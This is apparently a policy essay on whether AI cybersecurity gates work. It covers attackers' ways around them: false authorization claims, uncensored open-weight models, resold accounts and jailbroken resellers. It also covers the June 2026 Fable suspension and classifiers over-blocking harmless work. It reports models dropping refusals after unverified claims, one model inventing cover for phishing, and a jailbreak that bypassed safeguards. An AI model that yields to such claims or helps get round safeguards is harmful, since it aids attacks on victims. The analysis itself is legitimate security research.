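Talos found that safeguards gave little protection. Most of the attackers got the models to comply without a sophisticated jailbreak, often by saying that they had permission. One man running a bulk-email operation asked a model whether it was legal. The model's first response raised objections and described part of the plan as "phishing-adjacent". After he claimed that the recipients had once been users of his own website, the model dropped the objections and generated an innocent explanation for the evidence that the addresses had come from elsewhere.

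Other attackers had more trouble. Someone building a tool for denial-of-service attacks claimed to be testing his own equipment, and the model helped until his claim became implausible. After that it kept refusing, but it had already built the basic tool, and he seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs to use in an attack. A Portuguese-speaking user couldn't get the model to run an exploit against a live website or make a fake login form. In other sessions the same user said he owned a site, and the model helped him guess passwords. The model tried about 1.9 million passwords, and none worked.

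Only one of the cases clearly involved a change of model. A Spanish-speaking attacker wanted to find flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model's refusal only delayed him. He argued with the model for a long time, then switched to an uncensored one, which quickly found real flaws and copied a database with more than 1,300 users from at least one app.

Talos doesn't say how many logs it collected, so we can't calculate a success rate from its "most". The sample also leans towards careless hackers, since they exposed the logs through their own security mistakes, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. Axios adds that they mostly used closed models, which fits Walton's view, but the way Talos found the logs partly explains this. The tools Talos lists are mainly ways of using commercial models, so an attacker who had moved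 entirely to a model on their own computer would be less likely to appear in the sample.

Some of the logs also show work that no cybersecurity gate would be expected to stop. In one case, the attacker was secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers. In the recovered conversations, the AI repaired servers and fixed a login problem, as it might for any small business. Nothing in them links the AI to the mining tools.

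### What developers find on their own platforms

Developers have records of all requests to the models they host, but their published reports mostly describe accounts they have already caught. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the users had sought help with developing malware. The team scored each account's risk based on signs of the user's intent, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

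Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are doing more dangerous things with AI, though they accept that better detection may have contributed. The same figures could arise if safeguards were working. For example, if 33 of 100 accounts in the first half were at medium risk or higher, and 41 of the low-risk users then gave up, that share would rise to 56% without any more dangerous accounts. The study can't settle whether misuse as a whole went up or down, because it covers only 832 of the accounts Anthropic banned, chosen because the team knew enough about them to classify their techniques.

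The study ended before Anthropic launched Mythos Preview or Fable. Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), comes closest to evidence about a strict gate. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers included Russian spies whose AI agents rebuilt their malware whenever a security product detected it, and suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and it reports only one misuse of either, a case of illicit distillation.

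That is a good sign for the gate, but a fairly weak one. Fable was open to the public for less than three months of that period, and the June suspension took up part of that time. Anthropic picked the most notable cases it had found, and it can't report misuse it didn't detect. An attacker who tried Fable first could also show up as a user of Opus, because an Opus model answers the requests that Fable's classifiers block.

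The attackers also succeeded without Fable. One group of suspected ShinyHunters members stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records. If Fable's gate turned such people away, the most convenient substitute was another Anthropic model with looser safeguards. Consistent with this, a forum poster quoted by ReliaQuest called Fable 5 smarter but useless to anyone who couldn't get past its restrictions, and recommended verified access to GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic has since restricted cybersecurity work on Opus as well, so later reports should show whether these users moved again.

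OpenAI's reports show that an operation can return after a ban. OpenAI disrupted over 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing these reports, and October 2025. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a returning propaganda operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI also sometimes gets help finding misuse. It began investigating a Cambodian scam ring after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

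A refusal can stop one task without stopping the wider operation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person also asked it to edit status reports on a larger set of covert operations. Editing status reports is ordinary office work, so a filter that blocked it would block many legitimate requests. The two operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) were also propaganda, so we can't use them to judge whether OpenAI's cybersecurity gates work.

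Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes groups linked to China preparing for bans by trying out software that registers accounts automatically or pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single relay. If a developer closes one account in the pool, the others keep working. Few people would go to this trouble if an open-weight model served them just as well, so the pools are decent evidence that some attackers still strongly prefer the commercial models.

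### Different models for different tasks

If attackers use more than one model, that would explain much of the disagreement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that they may use different models at different stages of an operation. The same person could complain about ChatGPT on a forum, leave behind a Claude Code log that Talos later finds, and use an uncensored copy of Qwen for requests that Claude refuses. Researchers surveying forums would then be right to report a shift to open-weight models, and those searching for logs would also be right to report that attackers mostly use commercial ones.

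Talos's logs are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's own test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 1.5% of advanced hacking requests. The tasks were different, since much of what Talos saw was closer to ordinary programming. OpenAI also didn't mention any attempts to persuade the model, whereas Talos's attackers often lied to it. A low score on requests from people who accept the first refusal is a weak guide to how often the model complies when people argue.

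None of this evidence tests GPT-6 Cyber or the three tiers that Anthropic introduced in October 2026. It mostly concerns trained refusals and account bans on widely available models. Check Point's forum posts predate Mythos Preview, and ReliaQuest published its review about two weeks after Fable 5 came out. Talos usually doesn't name the model involved. Its finding that safeguards did little is a fair criticism of models that accept users' unverified claims, but developers introduced identity checks partly to address that weakness.

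On the evidence so far, most misuse probably stayed on commercial models despite the ordinary safeguards of early 2026. Those safeguards pushed some misuse to open-weight models and deterred some beginners, though nobody knows in what proportions. The stricter gates may have kept attackers off the strongest models, but for most of that time attackers had other good models to use.

### Open-weight models

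Uncensored open-weight models are easy to find. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks. The total doesn't show how many of the downloads go to criminals. It also overstates the number of distinct models, because different people often upload variants of the same one, though an attacker needs only one good model.

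How much an attacker loses by switching depends mainly on how far these models lag behind the leading ones. Running them also takes skill and hardware, as Walton mentioned, but criminals have started selling a way around that obstacle. Luciferus is an uncensored AI service sold by subscription on a hacking forum as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reported Sophos's finding that it can generate malware. Sophos's *Devil's advocate?* warns that the service makes it easier for people without technical skills to get into cybercrime. If services like this are reliable, Walton's reason for expecting attackers to stay with Claude and ChatGPT is weaker.

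Many criminal AI services are unreliable. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that most of the market is repackaged models and some of it is fraud. The best-known brand, WormGPT, closed in August 2023. ReliaQuest saw one of its modern namesakes advertised for $15 or $50 a month. These namesakes share no code with the original and often just pass the customer's prompts to a commercial model such as Grok or an open-weight one such as Mixtral, so counting brands exaggerates how many separate substitutes attackers have.

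### Less guarded hosted models

Another company's model may have weaker safeguards, and the attacker doesn't need any hardware to use it. Check Point saw forum members recommending providers they considered less strict. Sometimes a middleman gets past the safeguards for the attacker. Kriminal.ai is a chatbot that advertises to criminals on the open web and promises no filters. According to ThreatDown research described in Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, it resells jailbroken access to Grok.

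A service like Kriminal.ai depends on a company that can cut it off. If Grok's developer finds the accounts the service uses or fixes the weakness it exploits, every subscriber loses access at once. Hosted substitutes are therefore easier to shut down than open-weight ones, as long as the developer of the underlying model is willing to act. But a developer that improves its own gate can't stop people from switching to a service built on another company's model.

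Some attackers may not need a less guarded model. One developer built VoidLink, an advanced malware program for Linux, with a commercial coding product from ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. He produced more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week. The malware had initially looked to Check Point like months of work by a team. The developer knew a lot about security and gave the AI detailed specifications. Check Point doesn't report that he used an uncensored model.

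### Stolen and resold accounts

An attacker can also use the gated model through someone else's account. Rapid7 says that free tools and stolen access to legitimate services are often the default at the cheap end of the market. In Anthropic's report, an attacker used one stolen API key for about three weeks to target further victims, including a French retail chain. The account holder is billed for the attacker's use, which looks to the developer like an existing customer's activity.

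Accounts with verified access are worth more. ReliaQuest found a seller who first advertised them for $140 and later for as much as $600, citing high demand. Another forum member claimed to have paid $500 for one. These prices look plausible compared with the average of $439 that criminals paid in 2026 for access to a hacked victim. However, ReliaQuest couldn't confirm that the accounts existed, and the seller would have had a reason to claim high demand even if they didn't.

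If the accounts were real, their price implies that criminals found the ordinary safeguards enough of a nuisance to pay hundreds of dollars to avoid them. But $600 wouldn't deter any gang that expects a ransom. OpenAI's hardware-key rule for individual Daybreak users came in September 2026, after these adverts, but it can't stop an approved user from renting out an account and logging in for the renter.

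### False claims of authorization

Lying to the model costs an attacker no money, needs no new software and lets them keep using the best publicly available model. Most of the successful evasion in Talos's logs involved some form of lying. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models were in a difficult position because some people test security for a living.

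Fable's classifiers should make such lies less useful, because they block penetration testing for anyone without approved access, whatever the user types. To get verified access, an attacker would have to lie on the application form and support the lie with evidence. Some people will manage that, but it is much harder than telling a chatbot that they own the website.

### How AI substitutes compare with those for macros

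| Substitute for the gated model | Closest equivalent after the macro block | What the attacker gives up | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Links and PDFs, which companies couldn't ban | Quality, and money for hardware or a subscription | Nobody, once people have copies |
| Less guarded hosted model | Disk images, which avoided a check | Perhaps some quality | The other developer |
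| Stolen or resold account | A file in a folder that Office trusts | Money, and the account if the developer notices | The developer, one account at a time |
| False claim of authorization | Talking the victim through the unblocking steps | Almost nothing | The developer, by checking the claim |

Gangs that gave up macros had to work out a new way of delivering malware, test it and often replace it a few months later. Changing models is easier. The Spanish-speaking attacker in Talos's logs switched models mid-project and kept the same target. AI gates therefore probably displace misuse faster than the macro block did, at least among people who already know of another model.

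On the other hand, the harm from an average displaced attack could fall by more than it did with macros, for as long as the models attackers switch to are weaker. The substitutes for macros weren't necessarily any worse once they worked. A disk image, for example, could deliver the same Qakbot malware as a spreadsheet. But a weaker model may write an exploit that fails. In ratings from RAPTOR, an open-source security framework that Check Point discusses, the locally hosted models tested often wrote broken exploits, while the leading commercial models consistently wrote code that compiled, for about three cents per flaw.

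False claims differ from the other substitutes because the attacker lies to the model instead of the victim. An attacker who wanted a blocked macro to run had to fool each new victim, and some victims read the warning. An attacker who lies to a model can keep trying in new sessions until one works, then use the result against any number of people who never had a chance to be suspicious.

### What a before-and-after measurement would need

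Nobody has published either of the two numbers needed to calculate a displacement ratio for an AI gate. One of them, the fall in misuse of the gated model, is hard for even the developer to measure, because attackers who use two of the four ways around a gate stay on the gated model, where the developer may not recognize them.

As an invented example, suppose a developer detects all 100 people who misuse its model each month. After it adds a gate, it detects 40. Of the other 60, 20 have learned to lie convincingly, 10 have bought accounts, 20 have moved to an open-weight model and 10 have given up. The developer records a 60% fall in misuse. But misuse of its model has fallen by only 30%, because 30 people still misuse it undetected, and misuse across all models has fallen by only 10%, because 20 others have switched models. Any count of banned accounts has the same problem.

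Anthropic is probably best placed to estimate how much misuse really fell. It has gated Opus more tightly over time, and it could run the same detection methods on old and new traffic so that better detection didn't distort the comparison. It could also report how many blocked users tried again with a different story. Risk scores like those of Guru and colleagues would help show whether the people who left were the dangerous ones.

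Each developer can see only its own service, so its data alone can't show whether misuse has moved to other models. Developers already share leads about particular attackers, and in principle they could check whether a user banned by one had moved to another. That check would miss users who switched to open-weight models. In May 2026, Google's analysts described an exploit for a previously unknown flaw that criminals had planned to use on a large scale. The code had the tidy layout and textbook explanations typical of AI, including a made-up severity score. The analysts were confident that a model had helped write it and didn't believe it was Gemini, but they didn't say which model it was.

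## How much time does an AI gate buy?

The best open-weight models are still some months behind the leading closed ones, and for those months a gate can keep attackers from abilities they can't get elsewhere. This period starts when a developer has a dangerous capability and chooses not to release it freely, and lasts until attackers can get a substitute good enough for their purposes.

How much time a gate buys depends on the task. Open-weight models have been able to write a convincing phishing email for years, so gating that buys no time. Far fewer models can find an unknown flaw in a browser and turn it into a working attack, so a gate on that may force attackers to wait until open-weight developers catch up.

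### GPT-2's staged release in 2019

In 2019, OpenAI tried to gain time by releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of OpenAI's full model, trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's gate had delayed public access to such a model by about six months, and OpenAI kept the gate in place for another eleven weeks.

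When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had found people discussing misuse on public forums but nobody carrying it out. This is weak evidence about whether staging worked, because the replica had been available to anyone for the previous eleven weeks. GPT-2 probably wasn't much use to criminals. OpenAI did benefit from the delay, including by developing a detector that recognized about 95% of the full model's output in tests.

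### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure an open-weight model's lag by finding the closed model it matches and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects one research group's estimates, which put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives a longer overall lag for that model, which the Chinese company released in June. CAISI had earlier put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

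Three estimates cover only cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The newest, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), estimates it for a model from Moonshot, another Chinese company.

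| Source and date | Open-weight model | Overall lag | Lag on cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading models, on average | About 3 months | – |
| Digital Watch, on a test in April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | – |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January, on average | 4 months | – |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 4–7 months |
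| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | – | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 4 months, or 5 to the release of its weights |

The figures for GLM-5.2 in CAISI's row and for Kimi K3.1 Pro come from subtracting release dates.

A difference of a month or two between estimates doesn't mean much. In April 2026 Moonshot and OpenAI released Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 three days apart. Epoch AI scores them at 151.6 and 158.2 on its index of overall capability, but their uncertainty ranges overlap (148–159 and 155–166).

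The choice of test matters more. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a public set of difficult science questions, close to Mythos Preview's 92.9%. On CAISI's own unpublished test, which involves rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. A test can't show much of a lag when every good model scores near the maximum, and developers can also tune their models to public tests.

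The same lag in months can mean different gaps in capability. When Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 arrived in April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. In June, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks, so it matched models from before the jump. AISI warned that this result couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump as quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

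### What the substitute costs

Open-weight models also do the same work for less money. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so an attacker's costs could differ.

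A model that costs less per attempt can cost more per success. Suppose a weak model costs $46 a run and breaks into a network one time in ten, while a strong one costs $85 and succeeds seven times in ten. The attacker pays an average of $460 per break-in with the weak model and about $121 with the strong one. The weak model also fails an average of nine times before it succeeds, and each failure gives the victim a chance to notice the attack.

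The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so most people have to rent servers to run them. An attacker who wants to avoid leaving records with a hosting company may therefore have to wait longer than the lags in the table, until a model that runs on a consumer graphics card is capable enough. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models of that size matched the leading models from a year or less before.

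### When did the 2026 window close?

Anthropic began gating Mythos-level hacking on April 7, when it limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders. In June it predicted that many other companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. By August, one open-weight developer had come close to matching that class.

Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 that month with a short gate of its own. Only selected security partners could use it at first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but lower than both at writing exploits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with its partners. That is enough time to test a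 model, but rarely enough to fix many of the flaws it finds.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) treat this release as the end of the defenders' head start. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never got past Claude's. The comparison matters mostly for people who use Z.ai's hosted version, since anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

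Barry's estimate suggests the window may have lasted a little longer. If he counted back from GLM-5.3's launch, six to seven months earlier was January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. In that case, GLM-5.3 could be good enough for many attacks but still weaker than Mythos Preview.

By November attackers had a stronger substitute, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot had cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. The model still performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. The window for Mythos Preview therefore lasted between five and eight months, depending on which model counts as a good enough substitute.

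### What defenders did with the time

By early June, about two months into Project Glasswing, roughly 50 initial partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Finding a flaw protects users only once someone has confirmed that it is real, disclosed it to the software's maintainers and written a fix, and users have installed the fix. Anthropic's June announcement gives a total only for flaws found, and describes verifying, disclosing and patching them as the new bottleneck.

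The numbers of confirmed, disclosed and fixed flaws could differ widely. Suppose 80% of 10,000 reported flaws are real, maintainers hear about half of the real ones before the window closes, and they fix half of those. Then 8,000 flaws would be confirmed, 4,000 disclosed and 2,000 fixed. Even 2,000 fixes would be a lot of work for maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, but the other 6,000 real flaws would remain for an attacker with an open-weight model to find.

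Publishing a fix can even help attackers until users receive it. Open-source projects often publish the repaired code before they send users an update, and an attacker can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this on Firefox. GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Visiting a malicious page was enough to let an attacker read files on the user's computer.

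Defenders therefore need to get published fixes installed sooner, as well as find more flaws. Old installations can stay exposed for years, as happened with the Equation Editor flaw.

Some of the defensive work should remain useful after the window closes. Anthropic says many partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and to catch flaws in new software before release. It also suggests using such models to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors. These methods would leave fewer flaws for any attacker to find, even one with an equally capable model.

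But few organizations had the head start. Even after the June expansion, Glasswing had only about 200 partners, while Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The partners' work also protects many people outside the program, because everyone who installs a repair to widely used code benefits from it, but these repairs don't help a company whose weak point is its own badly configured server.

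### Have open-weight models made the debate moot?

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published on the security and law website Lawfare, Uren (2026) argued that governments can't keep dangerous models from bad actors. He wrote in June, before GLM-5.3 came out. In his view, ordinary hacking no longer needs a leading model, and open-weight models already help skilled attackers find flaws and work faster.

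Uren's main example is a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker wasn't very skilled, and left his résumé on a server he was using for attacks. He often gave the models vague instructions and let them work out the details. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got around each by rewording the request and stressing that he had authorization. Uren thinks an open-weight model running on the hacker's own computer could now do the same work.

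Uren concludes that governments should put less effort into mandatory safeguards and export bans, and more into securing computer systems for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk. The hacker's case only partly supports putting less effort into safeguards and bans. Like Talos's logs, it comes from models that accepted the user's claims without verification, so it doesn't test identity checks. It also involved work that many models can do, so it doesn't show whether a gate can delay harder attacks.

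The best models still had a large lead at exploiting real software flaws in summer 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a July model that Moonshot was about to release with open weights on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target. The leading models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

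The same evaluation included a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker can try again after a failure. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so all the models would probably do worse against a well-defended company.

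Uren accepted that open-weight models couldn't yet run a fully automated campaign on request. The disagreement is mostly about how useful a delay is. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only three months after Kimi K3, so any reassurance from the July results was short-lived. But Uren also wants governments and companies to prepare, which takes time. A gate that will fail in six months can still help if they use those months to repair their systems.

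Lambert doubts that the delay mattered much. In early October he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April. He expected more attacks, but thought they would look like an acceleration of existing trends. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little evidence of a major change.

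Later that month, there was a wave of critical flaw disclosures, which some people called Black October, and a rise in reported hacks. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely kept to his view but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. The wave doesn't settle the question, because defenders disclose flaws too, and more disclosures could mean that they are using AI well. A month is also too short to measure the effect of a new attack tool, since gangs took months to copy each other's replacements for macros.

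### An illustrative model of what a window is worth

A simple model, with invented numbers, separates the attacks that a gate prevents during the window from those that repairs prevent afterwards. Let N be the number of incidents a month without the gate, d the share that attackers would carry out anyway through substitutes, and T the length of the window in months. Let r be the fraction by which fixes made during the window reduce incidents over the following year. Then:

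- Incidents avoided during the window = N × (1 − d) × T
- Incidents avoided in the year after it = N × r × 12

If there are 100 incidents a month and 60% are displaced, a gate with a six-month window avoids 100 × 0.4 × 6 = 240 incidents. If the fixes cut incidents by 10% for the next year, they avoid another 120, for a total of 360. A three-month window with half the fixes avoids 120 incidents during the window and 60 over the next year, for a total of 180, or half as many.

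| Scenario | During the window | In the following year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months, 10% reduction from fixes | 240 | 120 | 360 |
| Three months, half the fixes | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Three months, but no fixes arrive in the first two | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Six months, defenders get no access | 240 | 0 | 240 |

The third row allows for the time it takes to confirm and disclose flaws. If fixes start arriving only after two months and then come at a steady rate, a six-month window yields four months of fixes and a three-month window yields one. Halving the window therefore loses three-quarters of the fixes. In practice the loss could be smaller, because defenders may repair the most dangerous flaws first and can keep working on known flaws after the window closes.

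In the fourth row, the developer withholds the model from everyone. Attackers wait just as long, but defenders have nothing to work with unless the developer finds flaws for them. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector was a small benefit of this kind.

Displacement is also unlikely to stay at 60% for the whole period, because the substitutes keep improving. If it rises steadily from 20% to 100% over six months, the gate still avoids 240 incidents, but it avoids 180 of them in the first three months. A developer that opened the gate after three months would allow only 60 more incidents, but would also lose any fixes that depended on keeping attackers out for longer.

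## What do gates cost defenders and ordinary users?

A gate causes problems for as long as it is in place, mostly for people who never meant any harm. The most extreme case was in June 2026, when all users of Claude Fable 5 lost access to the model because of a dispute over one jailbreak.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5 for vetted defenders. That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every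 leading model, not just Anthropic's.

At 1 p.m. the next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Early that evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls. Anthropic needed approval to give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

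Officials gave several reasons for the controls. They thought Amazon's report proved a threat to national security, and that Anthropic had dismissed the problem when it should have fixed it or paused access. One official also told Axios that other models didn't reach the bar Mythos had set. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

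The government was also uneasy about who already had Mythos. It had approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. But Anthropic told Semafor that officials hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

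Anthropic argued in its defence that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

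Many security experts agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter had more than 40 signatures by Sunday evening and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories, including the head of the security company Sophos and the security chief of Zoom, argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders while attackers could get the same help elsewhere. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully automated attacks. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had read Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask.

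The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The experts were judging what this jailbreak had unlocked, which seems to have been very little. Officials also worried about what the next one might unlock, since only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities. That worry is reasonable, but it applies to any gated model that the public can use. Anthropic had said at launch that it probably couldn't prevent every jailbreak, so a government that treats any bypass as grounds for withdrawal would in effect rule out public release. William Wright of Closed Door Security, who hadn't signed the letter, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* that the concern about jailbreaks was real but that cutting off access so abruptly would create chaos.

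The government let some US organizations have Mythos 5 back on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned on July 1, 19 days after it went offline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The technique had given attackers so little that ordinary programmers were interrupted more often for a very small gain in security. In September Anthropic began allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, though not to write exploits for them, and so permitted most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to do in June.

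The episode also led Anthropic to propose a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique was easy to use but would score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might have given officials an option between doing nothing and setting a 90-minute deadline.

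### How often Fable blocked harmless work

Anthropic reported at launch that safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks. Independent tests come closer to measuring the rate of mistaken blocks, because the testers weren't trying to attack anyone. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects their results from before the suspension.

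| Tester or test | Kind of task | Share that Fable's safeguards blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | A mix of ten tests of useful work | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many subjects | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These rates are probably higher than most users experienced, since tests of this kind include a lot of difficult science, but they do show how unevenly the blocks affected users. Someone writing a sales report might never have seen a block, while a biologist could hardly use the model at all. Vals AI also ran a set of graduate-level science questions. The combined accuracy was 93% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that were blocked, but only 56% when blocks counted as failures. The safeguards had therefore stopped Fable from answering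 more than a third of the questions that the two models got right between them.

Anthropic's main reply is that a blocked user still gets an answer from another good model. That is true in its own apps, but software that connects to Fable directly gets a refusal unless the developer has turned on substitution. Claude Code substituted Opus but recorded the switch in a separate log, which testers had to find to learn which model had done the work. Substitution can also lower quality. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable handled alone and 17.6% for those where Opus took over, though the latter may have been harder.

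Anthropic has also made the filters more precise, first for biology in August and then for cybersecurity. It expected Fable 5.1's new cybersecurity safeguards to interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less often per session than Fable 5's had. Pogorelec reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 cut cybersecurity blocks by about another 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If both cybersecurity figures applied to the same work, about 16% of the earlier blocks would remain. Part of the reduction comes from a rule change, since searching for software flaws no longer triggers the filter. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. It has published these figures as relative changes, so programmers can't use them to work out how often to expect a block.

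### Why a good filter still blocks mostly harmless requests

If attacks are rare enough, most of the requests a filter blocks will be harmless, even if the filter is rarely wrong. Suppose a model receives a million requests, 1 in 10,000 of which is an attack, and the filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. It would block 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. These numbers are invented, since developers don't publish the share of requests that are attacks.

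| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
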